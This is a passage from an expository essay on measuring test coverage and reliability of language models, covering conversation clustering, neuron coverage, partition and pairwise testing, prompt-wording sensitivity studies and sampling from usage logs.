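Engineers could use the aviation grid to find untested conditions, which appeared as empty cells. No cluster is empty, because software forms clusters from existing texts. A tester could therefore write a prompt for every cluster and still have no list of what people have yet to ask.

Clio also loses rare requests, because it discards clusters below a minimum size. CLIOPATRA gives 50 conversations as an example of that minimum. A kind of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 conversations will appear about ten times in a sample of 100,000, so Clio would discard it even if k-means put it in its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed, but they cannot determine the content of the missing requests.

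Categories can also fail to carry over to different traffic. The outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual.

Cohen and colleagues consider new topics a weak point of methods that rely on a fixed embedding model, though their own system also works on one batch of data at a time. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a system that assigns new complaints to existing clusters, splits or merges clusters as needed, and has a model describe what has changed. This keeps the list of clusters current, but each split or merger also changes the denominator of any coverage figure.

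### Five topics or eleven

In the toy example, an unstable grouping changes the coverage achieved by the same tests. Suppose a tester tries only messages A and F. In the first k-means result, they are in different clusters, so coverage is 100 per cent. In the second, both are in the cooking cluster, so coverage is 50 per cent.

Clusters found in larger data sets also vary between runs. The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings of the same texts agree, and it is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard methods often score only about 0.72 between runs. Results from k-means can also vary unless the starting centres stay the same, although *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* treats the method as deterministic and attributes its variation to the user's choice of k, the number of clusters.

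Density-based methods can give the same result at several settings and a very different one at another. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) applied HDBSCAN to 270,929 Reddit texts in six runs that requested between 10 and 15 topics. Five runs gave identical results, with five usable topics and 3,956 unassigned texts. The run that requested 12 topics produced 11 usable ones and left 14,015 texts unassigned. An operator who used the unassigned label to detect prompts outside the domain would have seen the share of flagged texts rise from 1.5 to 5.2 per cent, although the texts had not changed.

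Developers could avoid this by agreeing on one embedding model and one set of centres and freezing both. That would give them a finite, agreed list, as the first of the five conditions requires. With 1,000 clusters and 768 numbers for each centre, the list would contain 768,000 numbers. A regulator could check that two companies had used the same list, but could not tell what it left out by reading it.

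A frozen grouping can still be wrong. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested an older method called LDA, which describes each topic by how likely it is to produce each word. The study ran LDA 50 times on each of 50 collections of artificial text generated from known topics. The runs generally agreed more closely with one another than with the true topics.

Real conversations may have no single correct grouping. Cohen and colleagues give the example of film reviews, which someone could sort by genre or by whether the reviewer liked the film. Clio's results similarly depend on whether the analyst asks about a conversation's topic or the user's prompting style.

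### The missing "NOT"

Clio's summary of the question about the colonists left out the word "NOT". The same question without that word could have had the same summary and ended up in the same cluster, although it needs a different answer. This one example doesn't show how often such errors happen, but the omission is easy to explain, because the model has to summarize briefly what kind of help the user wants, and "NOT" doesn't affect that.

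Embedding the full text might not solve this. Suppose each word had a list of numbers, and a sentence's embedding were the average of those lists. Adding "not" to a 12-word sentence would then move the average only one-thirteenth of the way toward the list for "not". Changing the topic would usually move it much further, because several words would be replaced. Real embedding models take context into account and may separate such sentences better, so this example doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

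There is better evidence that embeddings can miss what makes a prompt difficult, since Zhou and colleagues' embedding-based assessor did slightly worse than guessing on unfamiliar benchmarks. Two texts can have similar embeddings and still make very different demands on a model.

### Names and edges

Tamkin and colleagues describe their data as "a continuous manifold of conversation types", meaning that one type blends into the next. The k-means algorithm still divides the data into separate clusters by assigning each text to its nearest centre. The boundaries between clusters are geometrically exact, but each cluster's name is only a model's description of a sample of the summaries.

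The mismatch is small inside a typical cluster. The team checked 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters and found that, on average, 3 per cent of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. For example, a request to analyse a stock might end up under "analyze business case studies". But this check does not count conversations that fit a cluster's name but were assigned to a different cluster, and the team warns that several clusters may describe the same behaviour. A developer who declared one cluster of requests for legal advice out of scope could therefore leave a very similar cluster in scope.

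Cluster names become less informative higher up the hierarchy. In the WildChat data, the category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" contained both a philosophical question about what is real and a technical one about graphics processors. A reader could learn very little from knowing that a safety claim covered this category.

### Counting neurons

Clusters group texts by similarity, but a tester could also describe a prompt by what happens inside the model when it processes the prompt. This might address Ryan and McDermid's worry about attributes chosen by people. The best-known method, neuron coverage, dates from a 2017 testing tool called DeepXplore and resembles counting the lines of code that a test executes. A neuron is a small unit of the network that outputs a number, and a set of tests covers it if at least one test pushes that number above a threshold t:

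coverage = (neurons whose highest output exceeds t) / (all neurons).

If the highest outputs of four neurons are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, coverage is 50 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 75 per cent at 0.25. Some later versions, such as boundary coverage, instead count how often outputs fall outside the range seen in training.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven such measures on language models to find out whether coverage rises because tests reveal errors or only because the tests are new. For each classification task, they took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made two slightly altered versions of them, one that left the model's answer unchanged and one that made it wrong. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" led a model to judge two different questions equivalent.

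Adding the texts that caused errors usually raised coverage, but on average by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding the harmless variants. In models of the type used for chatbots, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 points with the error-causing texts and by 21.6 points with the harmless ones. With a low threshold, the original texts already covered every neuron in one model, so no further test could have raised its score. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a set of tests will find faults.

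Neuron coverage was better at measuring variety. It ranked sets of texts correctly by how diverse they were in 44 of 56 cases, and by how evenly they represented different categories in 30 of 33. It also helped guide the search for failures. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts with each of five strategies. Four of the strategies further altered any text that raised a given kind of coverage.

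| What guided the search | Texts that caused an error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Coverage above the training range | 1,801 |
| Coverage above or below the training range | 1,815 |
| All three measures | 2,045 |

Using all three measures together exposed 29 per cent more errors than random changes did. Ren and colleagues call the improvement slight and question whether it justifies the extra computation, but a tester who badly needs examples of failure might well decide that it does. The text features in STELLAR-D helped find faults in much the same way.

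The models in the study date from 2018 to 2023 and are far smaller than current ones, so the numbers may not hold for newer models. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's output over all the words in a text, which could dilute the effect of one decisive word such as "not". A developer also could not use neurons to state the limits of a safety claim, because nobody can tell from a list of active neurons which prompts the claim covers.

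### People choose the axes

In a hybrid scheme, people decide which attributes matter and take the values from the data. Clio already works partly this way, since an analyst writes the question that each summary answers. Anthropic warns that a poorly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that such errors are hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. Its own teams revise their questions over several weeks.

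Another option is to take the values from an existing list and use the data only to measure how common each one is. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) did this with O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up different occupations, using Clio to assign each conversation to the best-fitting task. As a check, the researchers also used Clio to form clusters from the conversations and matched those clusters to tasks. The two methods gave similar results for many questions, such as how much use came from each group of occupations. Broad frequencies can therefore stay similar when the method changes, even if some individual conversations get a different label.

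A developer could combine these ideas by having people choose an attribute, such as topic, and having a model propose values from a month of prompts. People would then merge overlapping values, define each one and freeze the list. They could also add topics that nobody has asked about yet but that would be dangerous to get wrong, which clustering alone cannot do. The labelling model could answer "none of these", as in CALLIOPE. If the share of prompts with that label rose from 2 per cent when the list was new to 6 per cent a year later, the developer would know that the list needed revising.

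This would give testers a readable list and a stable denominator. It would also warn operators when users start asking about new things, but only if those things don't fit the hand-chosen attributes. If nobody had made the patient's weight an attribute, both paracetamol questions would fit under "medicines", and the share of prompts labelled "none of these" would not change.

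## Do prompts with the same attributes get similar behaviour?

The two paracetamol questions are likely to end up in the same cell whether people or software draw the boundaries. A tester who tries only the question about the 70-kilo patient can mark that cell as covered, but the result is little evidence about the 7-kilo patient unless the model handles both questions equally well. This is why the last of the five conditions is that a system behaves similarly within a cell. Software engineers debated this condition long before language models, because ordinary programs also have far more possible inputs than anyone can test.

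### When one test can stand for a cell

Partition testing divides the inputs into cells and tests each one, while random testing ignores the cells and draws from all the inputs. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a cell homogeneous if the program either succeeds on every input in it or fails on every one. One test is then enough for the whole cell.

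Suppose a program has 100 possible inputs and fails on 8 of them. Two random tests, drawn with replacement so that the same input can come up twice, find a failure with probability 1 − 0.92², or about 0.15. For partition testing, Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, give the formula

P = 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × …,

where θ₁ is the failure rate in cell 1 and n₁ is the number of tests there. With two cells and one test in each, everything depends on where the boundary runs.

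| How the tester divides the 100 inputs | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| No division (two random tests) | 0.15 |
| The 8 failing inputs, and the other 92 | 1.00 |
| Two halves, with all 8 failures in one half | 0.16 |
| Two halves, with 4 failures in each | 0.15 |
| 1 sound input, and the other 99 | 0.08 |

The last division is worse than none, because it uses half the tests on one input that never fails. According to Chen and colleagues, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) found in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all cells are the same size and get equally many tests. Chen and colleagues extend this guarantee to cells of different sizes, provided that testers allocate tests in proportion to size. Any other allocation can do worse than random testing, depending on where the failures are. A grid of prompts with one test per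 cell doesn't meet this condition, because "cooking, English, under 5 minutes" is much bigger than "law, Icelandic, more than 8 hours", however one measures size.

Dividing inputs into cells, even sensible ones, helps less than most people expect. Hamlet and Taylor simulated many programs and ways of dividing their inputs into cells, and in their first set of simulations random testing was always at least 80 per cent as likely as partition testing to find a failure. Making the cells more homogeneous hardly mattered. Having a few cells where failures were concentrated helped more, but this requires some idea of where the program is likely to fail.

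If every cell were perfectly homogeneous, passing one test in each would prove the program correct. Because that would amount to a proof, Hamlet and Taylor think testers cannot in general obtain such cells. They calculate that with realistic cells, passing one test in each of 100 cells gives high confidence only that the program fails on fewer than about 1 input in 25, even though a tester could report 100 per cent coverage.

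*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing are wrong. Even Hamlet and Taylor call the method essential to software development and the only way to look for rare, catastrophic failures. They object to treating a set of passed partition tests as evidence that the software is reliable.

### The same question in other words

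Testers can check part of this condition for language models by rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. Its topic, language, intent, length and tool access stay the same, so if the model's success changes, the cell is not homogeneous. Unchanged success doesn't show that the cell is homogeneous, because the cell also contains prompts that ask different questions.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) found that trivial changes of format could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues suspected that the scoring caused such differences. Many evaluations check for an answer in one exact form, or compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. Both methods can miss a correct answer that the model phrases differently.

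Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. On one science benchmark, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when they scored its answers by their probabilities. The standard deviation was half a point when another language model judged the answers. They conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artifact of how models are evaluated.

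This is convincing for average scores, but less so for individual questions. To check the judge, people marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27 per cent of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. This rose to 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The average hardly changes because switching templates makes some answers wrong and others right.

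Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this cancelling directly in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had a model paraphrase questions from four benchmarks, discarded near-copies, and used two automated checks to remove paraphrases whose meaning had changed. They then ran 13 models with random sampling switched off. The table shows results for GPT-4.1, which was one of the most accurate models in the study but is well behind today's models.

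| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common result across wordings | Questions where those two results differ | Questions where any wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

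On SimpleQA, accuracy changed by only a tenth of a point, but about one question in seven got a different result. Some of those differences were between a wrong answer and a refusal to guess, which count as separate results in the study. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but not completely so.

### How much of the variation comes from wording?

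Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, put a number on the share of a model's variation that comes from how people write the prompt. They score each answer Y as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then split the variance into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item is the variance between questions, some of which are harder than others. V_prompt is the average variance between versions of the same question. Suppose a model gets one question right in every version and another right in half of them. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance between versions is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, so V_prompt is 0.125. Two-thirds of the total variance therefore comes from the prompt.

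For most of the open-weight models in the study, the share was about half. It was lower for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but still more than a quarter. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and cannot separate the effect of wording from chance differences between runs. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. The two commercial models had less variance overall, so the same share represents a smaller amount of variance for them than for the open-weight models.

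The effect on performance depends heavily on the kind of change. Typos, missing words and odd spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score across six benchmarks by up to 6.5 points, whereas paraphrases lowered it by at most 0.4. For GPT-5, the figures were 9.3 and 5.7. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be unusually easy for other models to read, in which case testing with them would underestimate how much performance drops on real users' prompts.

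Results from late 2026 are also mixed. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), rewording 262 prompts about protective decisions produced no statistically reliable shift in the overall behaviour of four models. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to imagine a creature from another planet and scores the structural novelty of their answers. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the standard wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five other wordings, the largest change of any model in the study. Some of that change is probably noise, since each wording had only ten answers, but wording can affect the result more when the task is open-ended.

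Agents choose a series of actions, so a small early difference can change everything after it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on web research and customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times with the same wording and also tried five paraphrases. The models coped well with technical faults such as failed tools, but their sensitivity to paraphrase varied substantially, and the newest models generally showed modest improvements. Even when the wording was identical, repeated runs of a task often ended differently.

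They measure robustness to wording as the accuracy on paraphrases divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This can hide the cancelling that Faghih and colleagues found. An agent that completes only tasks 1 to 10 out of 20 with the original wording, and only tasks 11 to 20 with the paraphrases, would get a perfect score. Testers need to compare results task by task to find out whether one test can stand in for others.

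### Is there a missing attribute?

If some feature of wording reliably caused failures, testers could add it to the list of attributes and split each cell by it. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looked for similar features in prompts that tell a model how to grade answers. It coded 50 prompts on six dimensions, including how strictly they specified the output format and what role they gave the judge. None of the six identified wording that consistently increased agreement between judges. Cells based on demand levels may be more uniform than cells based on topic, since demand levels predict success, but two phrasings of one question would still fall in the same cell.

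Judges' sensitivity to wording also complicates the argument about scoring. Hua and colleagues' judges agreed well with people, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two older models equivalent grading instructions in different words, and one model's preferred answer stayed the same on only 8 of 10 questions, the other's on 7. That sample is tiny, but *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) has a larger one and reports that minor changes to a judge's instructions can shift results by 1 to 5 points, compared with at most 0.6 points from changing the randomness setting. A tester who sees a difference of 3 points between two cells should therefore check that it remains when the judge's instructions are reworded.

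Scoring can even create differences between cells. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rescored multiple-choice tests using paraphrases of the answer options, which narrowed the gaps between languages. Part of a model's apparent weakness in Spanish may come from an awkward translation of the right answer.

### Small changes on the road

Driving doesn't fully meet the condition either. The Tempe collision and the comma.ai images both suggest that a camera system can give different outputs for inputs in the same cell.

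But vehicle engineers have two advantages. Only part of the vehicle is learned, and the rest, such as the brakes, behaves much more predictably. The vehicle also classifies most objects many times as it approaches them, so it can slow down when the classifications conflict, whereas a language model usually gets only one version of a question.

A model can also paraphrase a prompt itself. Faghih and colleagues had seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six of them got more questions right. However, some mainly guessed more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with almost no increase in wrong ones. When a self-driving car is uncertain, slowing down is safer than guessing. The closest equivalent for a language model would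 be to compare its answers to the different paraphrases and say it is uncertain when they conflict.

### Testing a cell more than once

If behaviour varies within cells, a coverage figure can make a model look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of the prompts in each of 100 cells. A tester who tries one prompt per cell will see about ten failures. If the developer then fixes the model's answers to only those ten prompts, every cell will have a passed test and coverage will be 100 per cent, but the model will still fail on almost 10 per cent of prompts. Hamlet and Taylor warn that a final test built from the tests used for debugging is particularly untrustworthy.

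To measure the variation, testers could take several different prompts from a cell, write each in several ways, and run every version more than once. The calculation that Romanou and colleagues use for benchmarks would then show where the variation comes from. Imagine that testers try ten prompts in ten wordings each in a cooking cell and a medicines cell, and that repeated runs always agree:

| | Cooking | Medicines |
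|---|---|---|
| What fails | Every prompt, in one of its ten wordings | One prompt, in all ten wordings |
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Variance between prompts | 0 | 0.09 |
| Variance between wordings | 0.09 | 0 |
| Prompts that succeed in every wording | 0% | 90% |

A single test has the same chance of passing in either cell, but the remedies differ. In the medicines cell, the testers should look for an attribute that sets the failing prompt apart, such as the patient's weight, and split the cell there. Splitting the cooking cell by subject would not help, because the model is sensitive to wording on every prompt in it. The developer would have to reduce that sensitivity. If repeated runs of the same text also gave different results, splitting the cell by any attribute of the prompt would still leave mixed results, and testers could only estimate how often the model fails there.

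## How many combinations of attributes would have to be tested?

Ten prompts in ten wordings each make 100 tests per cell, so testing all 200,000 cells in the grid would take 20 million tests. To avoid such numbers, testers of ordinary software try to include every combination of two or three attribute values somewhere in their tests, and accept that they will never test most of the complete combinations.

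### From 200,000 tests to 50

The grid has 20 topics, 50 languages, 10 intents, 5 lengths and 4 tool settings. Full coverage requires at least one test for every combination of these values. Single-value coverage requires only that each value appear in at least one test. Each prompt has a value for all five attributes, so 50 prompts, one per language, can also cover every topic, intent, length and tool setting. But the only Icelandic prompt might be about cooking, and law might be tested in just two or three languages.

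Pairwise coverage requires every pair of values to appear in at least one test. This grid needs at least 1,000 prompts, because there are 50 × 20 = 1,000 pairs of topic and language, and each prompt can cover only one of them. Each prompt also covers nine other pairs, and a careful arrangement fits the grid's remaining 1,440 pairs into the same 1,000 prompts.

| Standard | What must appear in some test | Minimum number of tests |
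|---|---|---|
| Single-value | Every value | 50 |
| Pairwise | Every pair of values | 1,000 |
| Three-way | Every combination of three values | 10,000 |
| Four-way | Every combination of four values | 50,000 |
| Full | Every cell | 200,000 |

Each minimum is the product of the sizes of the largest attributes, so adding a small attribute does not raise it. For example, adding a supervision attribute with three levels would leave the pairwise minimum at 1,000. Dividing the topics more finely, into 200 instead of 20, would raise that minimum to 10,000.

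Pairwise tests can easily miss a fault that appears only when three values occur together. For example, "1.500 euros" in German means fifteen hundred euros, but a model might read it as one and a half when it makes a payment. This fault requires a German prompt, a financial topic and a tool that can act outside the workspace. Only one of the 1,000 prompts is in German and about finance, and if the arrangement spreads the four tool settings evenly, there is about a one in four chance that this prompt has the tool setting needed to reveal the fault.

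### Covering arrays

Testers arrange such tests in a covering array, a table with one row per test and one column per attribute. In a pairwise array, any two columns contain every pair of their values. Three yes-or-no attributes have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Attachment | Web search | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
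| 4 | yes | yes | no |

The reduction in tests grows with the number of attributes. In an example from LogiGear Magazine, 13 tests cover every three-way combination of ten two-valued variables, while testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024. Finding the smallest set of tests is computationally very hard, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, so practical tools produce one that is nearly the smallest.

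### How many conditions does a fault need?

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that software faults seldom depend on four or five conditions at once. Pairwise testing, which covers every pair of settings, can therefore expose most of them. The paper drew partly on an earlier review of medical device recalls, in which 109 reports had enough detail to show how many conditions triggered the failure. Testing all pairs would have exposed 97 per cent of these faults, and the most complex needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

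If no fault in a program needs more than six conditions to trigger it, testing every six-way combination would be nearly as good as testing everything. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern of faults depending on only a few conditions the interaction rule, but warns that relying on it doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

The 97 per cent may be too high, because 233 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices in the review lacked enough detail, and these could include more of the complicated failures, which are harder to diagnose. Pairwise testing also did less well on the Remote Agent, an AI planning program that NASA flew on a spacecraft in the 1990s. It found over 80 per cent of two kinds of planning fault but only about half of the faults in the program's engine and interface. *Can Pairwise Testing Perform Comparably to Manually Handcrafted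 Testing* (2017) found that pairwise tests were as good as engineers' handwritten tests at detecting faults in 64 per cent of the industrial control programs tested.

### Does the pattern hold for language models?

A plausible reason the interaction rule holds in ordinary software is that programmers rarely write code that combines more than a few conditions. NIST gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. A language model has no such conditions written into its code, and its answer can depend on all the words in the prompt together. Fault reports from browsers and medical devices are therefore weak evidence about how many attributes have to interact before a language model fails.

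Kuhn and colleagues also limit their argument to software whose variables have a few discrete values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Prompts fit neither condition well, because one topic covers many questions and the later steps of a conversation or an agent's task depend on the earlier ones.

Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* that covering arrays normally assume deterministic software, where testing each combination once is enough. The model they tested sometimes gave different answers to the same text, so they suggest including each combination more than once.

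The number of times each pair of values must be tested depends on how often it causes a failure. If a pair makes a model fail on 30 per cent of prompts, one test has a 30 per cent chance of exposing the problem, and nine tests have a chance of 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96 per cent. Testing every pair nine times would take at least 9,000 prompts. The 1,000-prompt array tests each pair of topic and language only once, but each pair of length and tool setting about 50 times. It would almost certainly expose a weakness in long tasks with powerful tools, but would probably miss an equally serious one in legal questions in Icelandic.

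### Writing prompts from attribute values

A row of a covering array is a list of attribute values, which still have to be turned into a prompt. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original version of STELLAR-D, the search framework for finding failures, writes requests to an in-car navigation assistant. It chooses values for 13 features, such as venue, cuisine, rating, politeness and missing words. A language model then turns the values into a sentence of at most 12 words. For example, "bar", "italian", "rating:4" and "tone:polite" become "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

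Two experts reviewed 50 of these requests and judged 93.5 per cent valid on average. At that rate, about 65 of the 1,000 pairwise prompts would be invalid. The array has only one prompt for each combination of topic and language, so someone would have to check each prompt before counting its pairs as covered.

The 13 features have 11,664,000 combinations. In the newer study, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, a car-control assistant has 1.87 billion combinations. That study compares random tests, four-way combinatorial tests, and the original guided search, which keeps changing the tests that come closest to causing a failure. Each method had two hours per run, enough for roughly 900 tests. The table shows the average number of failures in the open-source versions of both assistants.

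| Assistant | Model | Random | Combinatorial | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71 | 72 | 152 |
| Navigation | GPT-4o | 22 | 22 | 47 |
| Navigation | GPT-5 | 56 | 49 | 209 |
| Car control | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16 | 46 | 56 |
| Car control | GPT-4o | 19 | 61 | 82 |
| Car control | GPT-5 | 40 | 66 | 133 |

For navigation, combinatorial tests were no better than random ones. This is not very surprising, because random tests cover most small combinations by chance. Four features with four values each have 256 combinations, and 900 random tests would include about 97 per cent of them. Better coverage of combinations therefore does not easily explain why combinatorial tests did much better in car control. The failures they found there were also less varied. In samples of equal size, these failures fell into 28 per cent of the known groups of similar failures,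 compared with 54 per cent for random tests. In BMW's own versions of the two assistants, neither method was consistently better.

A covering array can also vary the order of items. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, multiple-choice questions with the four options rearranged. Four options have 24 possible orders, but six are enough for any three options to appear in every order relative to one another. The model got 88 per cent of the original marketing questions right, but at least one of the six orders changed its answer to 21 per cent of the marketing questions.

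On four subjects, the team also tried all the other orders. The six orders alone revealed between 78 and 100 per cent of the questions on which any order changed the answer. This is a good result for a quarter of the work, but the team did not try six random orders, which might have done as well. The 100 per cent was for algebra, where the model's accuracy was 21 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. If a model is guessing, almost any rearrangement would change its answers.

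*TCARD* (2026) uses a small set of prompts to screen which instructions are worth including. It has 15 optional instructions, such as assigning the model a role or asking it to check its work, and each prompt contains exactly three. A design includes 21 of the 455 possible prompts and tests each on the same 200 mathematics problems. Every prompt contains three pairs of instructions, so 21 prompts can include at most 63 of the 105 pairs. This is reasonable for finding which instructions help on average, but a tester looking for two instructions that conflict would need at least 35 prompts to cover every pair.

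The list of attributes can also grow quickly. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) suggests factors for testing military systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. These factors include the user's expertise, jargon, false assumptions in the prompt, and whether the documents contain the answer at all. For typos alone, O'Brien lists three kinds of affected word and seven kinds of error, which makes 21 combinations before counting the number of typos. Adding typos to the grid as one attribute with 22 values (those 21 plus "no typo") would raise the pairwise minimum to 50 × 22 = 1,100. O'Brien concludes that even a simple system soon has too many factors to test, so evaluators have to set priorities.

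### Covering the requirements in one prompt

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a single prompt a set of tests covers. The prompt asks a language model to write a program, and the tests check that program. *PromptPex* had reported that natural-language instructions lacked such a measure.

One of their prompts asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, or returns −1 if n is greater than m. If a program leaves out the last rule, two ordinary tests can run every line and reach 100 per cent code coverage without checking that rule.

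The method works in four steps:

1. Software splits the prompt into requirements, usually sentences.
2. A language model reads the prompt and one test, and gives a probability p that the test follows from the requirements. Its "surprise" is H = −log p.
3. The software makes the model pay more attention to one requirement, by increasing the weight of those words in its calculations, and measures H again.
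4. If H falls by more than a set threshold, the test covers that requirement.

For example, if p rises from 0.60 to 0.75, H falls from 0.51 to 0.29. Prompt coverage is the fraction of requirements that at least one test covers. In the averaging example, tests that never use an n greater than m would cover two of the three requirements.

To check whether the measure is useful, Tambon and colleagues collected programs with faults that an initial set of tests had missed. They had GPT-4.1-nano write more tests, guided either by the lines of code not yet run or by the requirements not yet covered.

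| Source of the programming tasks | Faulty programs | Detected with code coverage | Detected with prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 16 (18.2%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 16 (23.5%) | 39 (57.4%) |

The paper's "30+% more faults" is a difference in percentage points. Prompt coverage found more than twice as many faults as code coverage, but code coverage found nine that prompt coverage missed, so it makes sense to use both.

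Some of the advantage may come from the information given to the test-writing model. With code coverage, the model received the faulty program, and its tests often triggered the fault without detecting it. On HumanEval+, they triggered 61.4 per cent of the faults but detected only 18.2 per cent, perhaps because the model treated the program's wrong output as correct. Giving the model the requirements without the coverage marks would show how much the marks themselves contribute.

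Tambon and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not reflect how a model reasons. They tested only Python tasks with fairly short prompts, and the method requires access to a model's internals. Prompt coverage also has a total to measure against only because someone has already written the prompt. A test set could cover all three requirements of the averaging function without providing any evidence about the next prompt a user writes.

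### Few combinations are impossible

In aviation, the laws of motion helped testers discard more than half of the cells in the collision-avoidance grid. Cells in the language grid are harder to discard. Even a combination that sounds absurd, such as "Cooking, Icelandic, getting advice, more than 8 hours, tools that can act outside the workspace", could describe someone in Reykjavik who is planning a wedding dinner and wants the model to order the ingredients.

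STELLAR's rules for removing combinations show how quickly pruning turns into guessing what people will say. For navigation, the rules remove the type of food from requests for car repair, and both food and price from requests for hospitals or museums, although plenty of people want a cheap museum or one with a good café. Sorokin and colleagues used no such rules for open-ended questions to a model, because they saw no clear conflicts they could remove without introducing bias.

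The operator can rule out combinations that its software prevents. If free accounts have no tools, nobody has to test free accounts with email access. Some attributes also apply only when another has a certain value. For example, file type applies only when the input includes an attachment.

Any further pruning means dropping cells that are possible but rare. Suppose half of the 200,000 cells each receive an average of 1 in 20 million prompts. Together they hold 0.5 per cent of the traffic, or five million prompts a month for a service that receives a billion. Dropping these cells may be a sensible use of a limited budget, but the developer should say that it left them untested.

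Pruning cells also does little to shorten a pairwise test. A tester can get below 1,000 prompts only by excluding every cell that combines a particular topic with a particular language. For example, removing 100 of the 200 cells that combine law with Icelandic still leaves that pair to test.

### Reporting the result

If the model passes all 1,000 prompts, the developer can report testing each of the 2,440 pairs of values on its list at least once without a failure. The report has to include the list. With 200 topics, 1,000 prompts would cover at most a tenth of the pairs of topic and language.

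*A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) notes that pairwise testing does not weight input values. Here, Icelandic and English get 20 prompts each, and only one of the English prompts is about health, so the result is not a failure rate for real users.

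## What can a sample of prompts show about untested ones?

Testers who want to estimate the failure rate for real users can draw prompts at random from a log of real conversations, instead of writing one for each combination of attributes. They still need the log to know what people ask, but they don't have to sort it by attribute.

### Sampling from the operational profile

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses the operational profile, or how often each kind of input occurs in actual use, to calculate the chance that the next request ends in failure:

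p = Σ P(x) F(x).

Here P(x) is the probability that the next prompt is x, and F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. If the model's answers to x vary, F(x) can be the share that fail. Two people using the same model can have very different failure rates because they send it different prompts.

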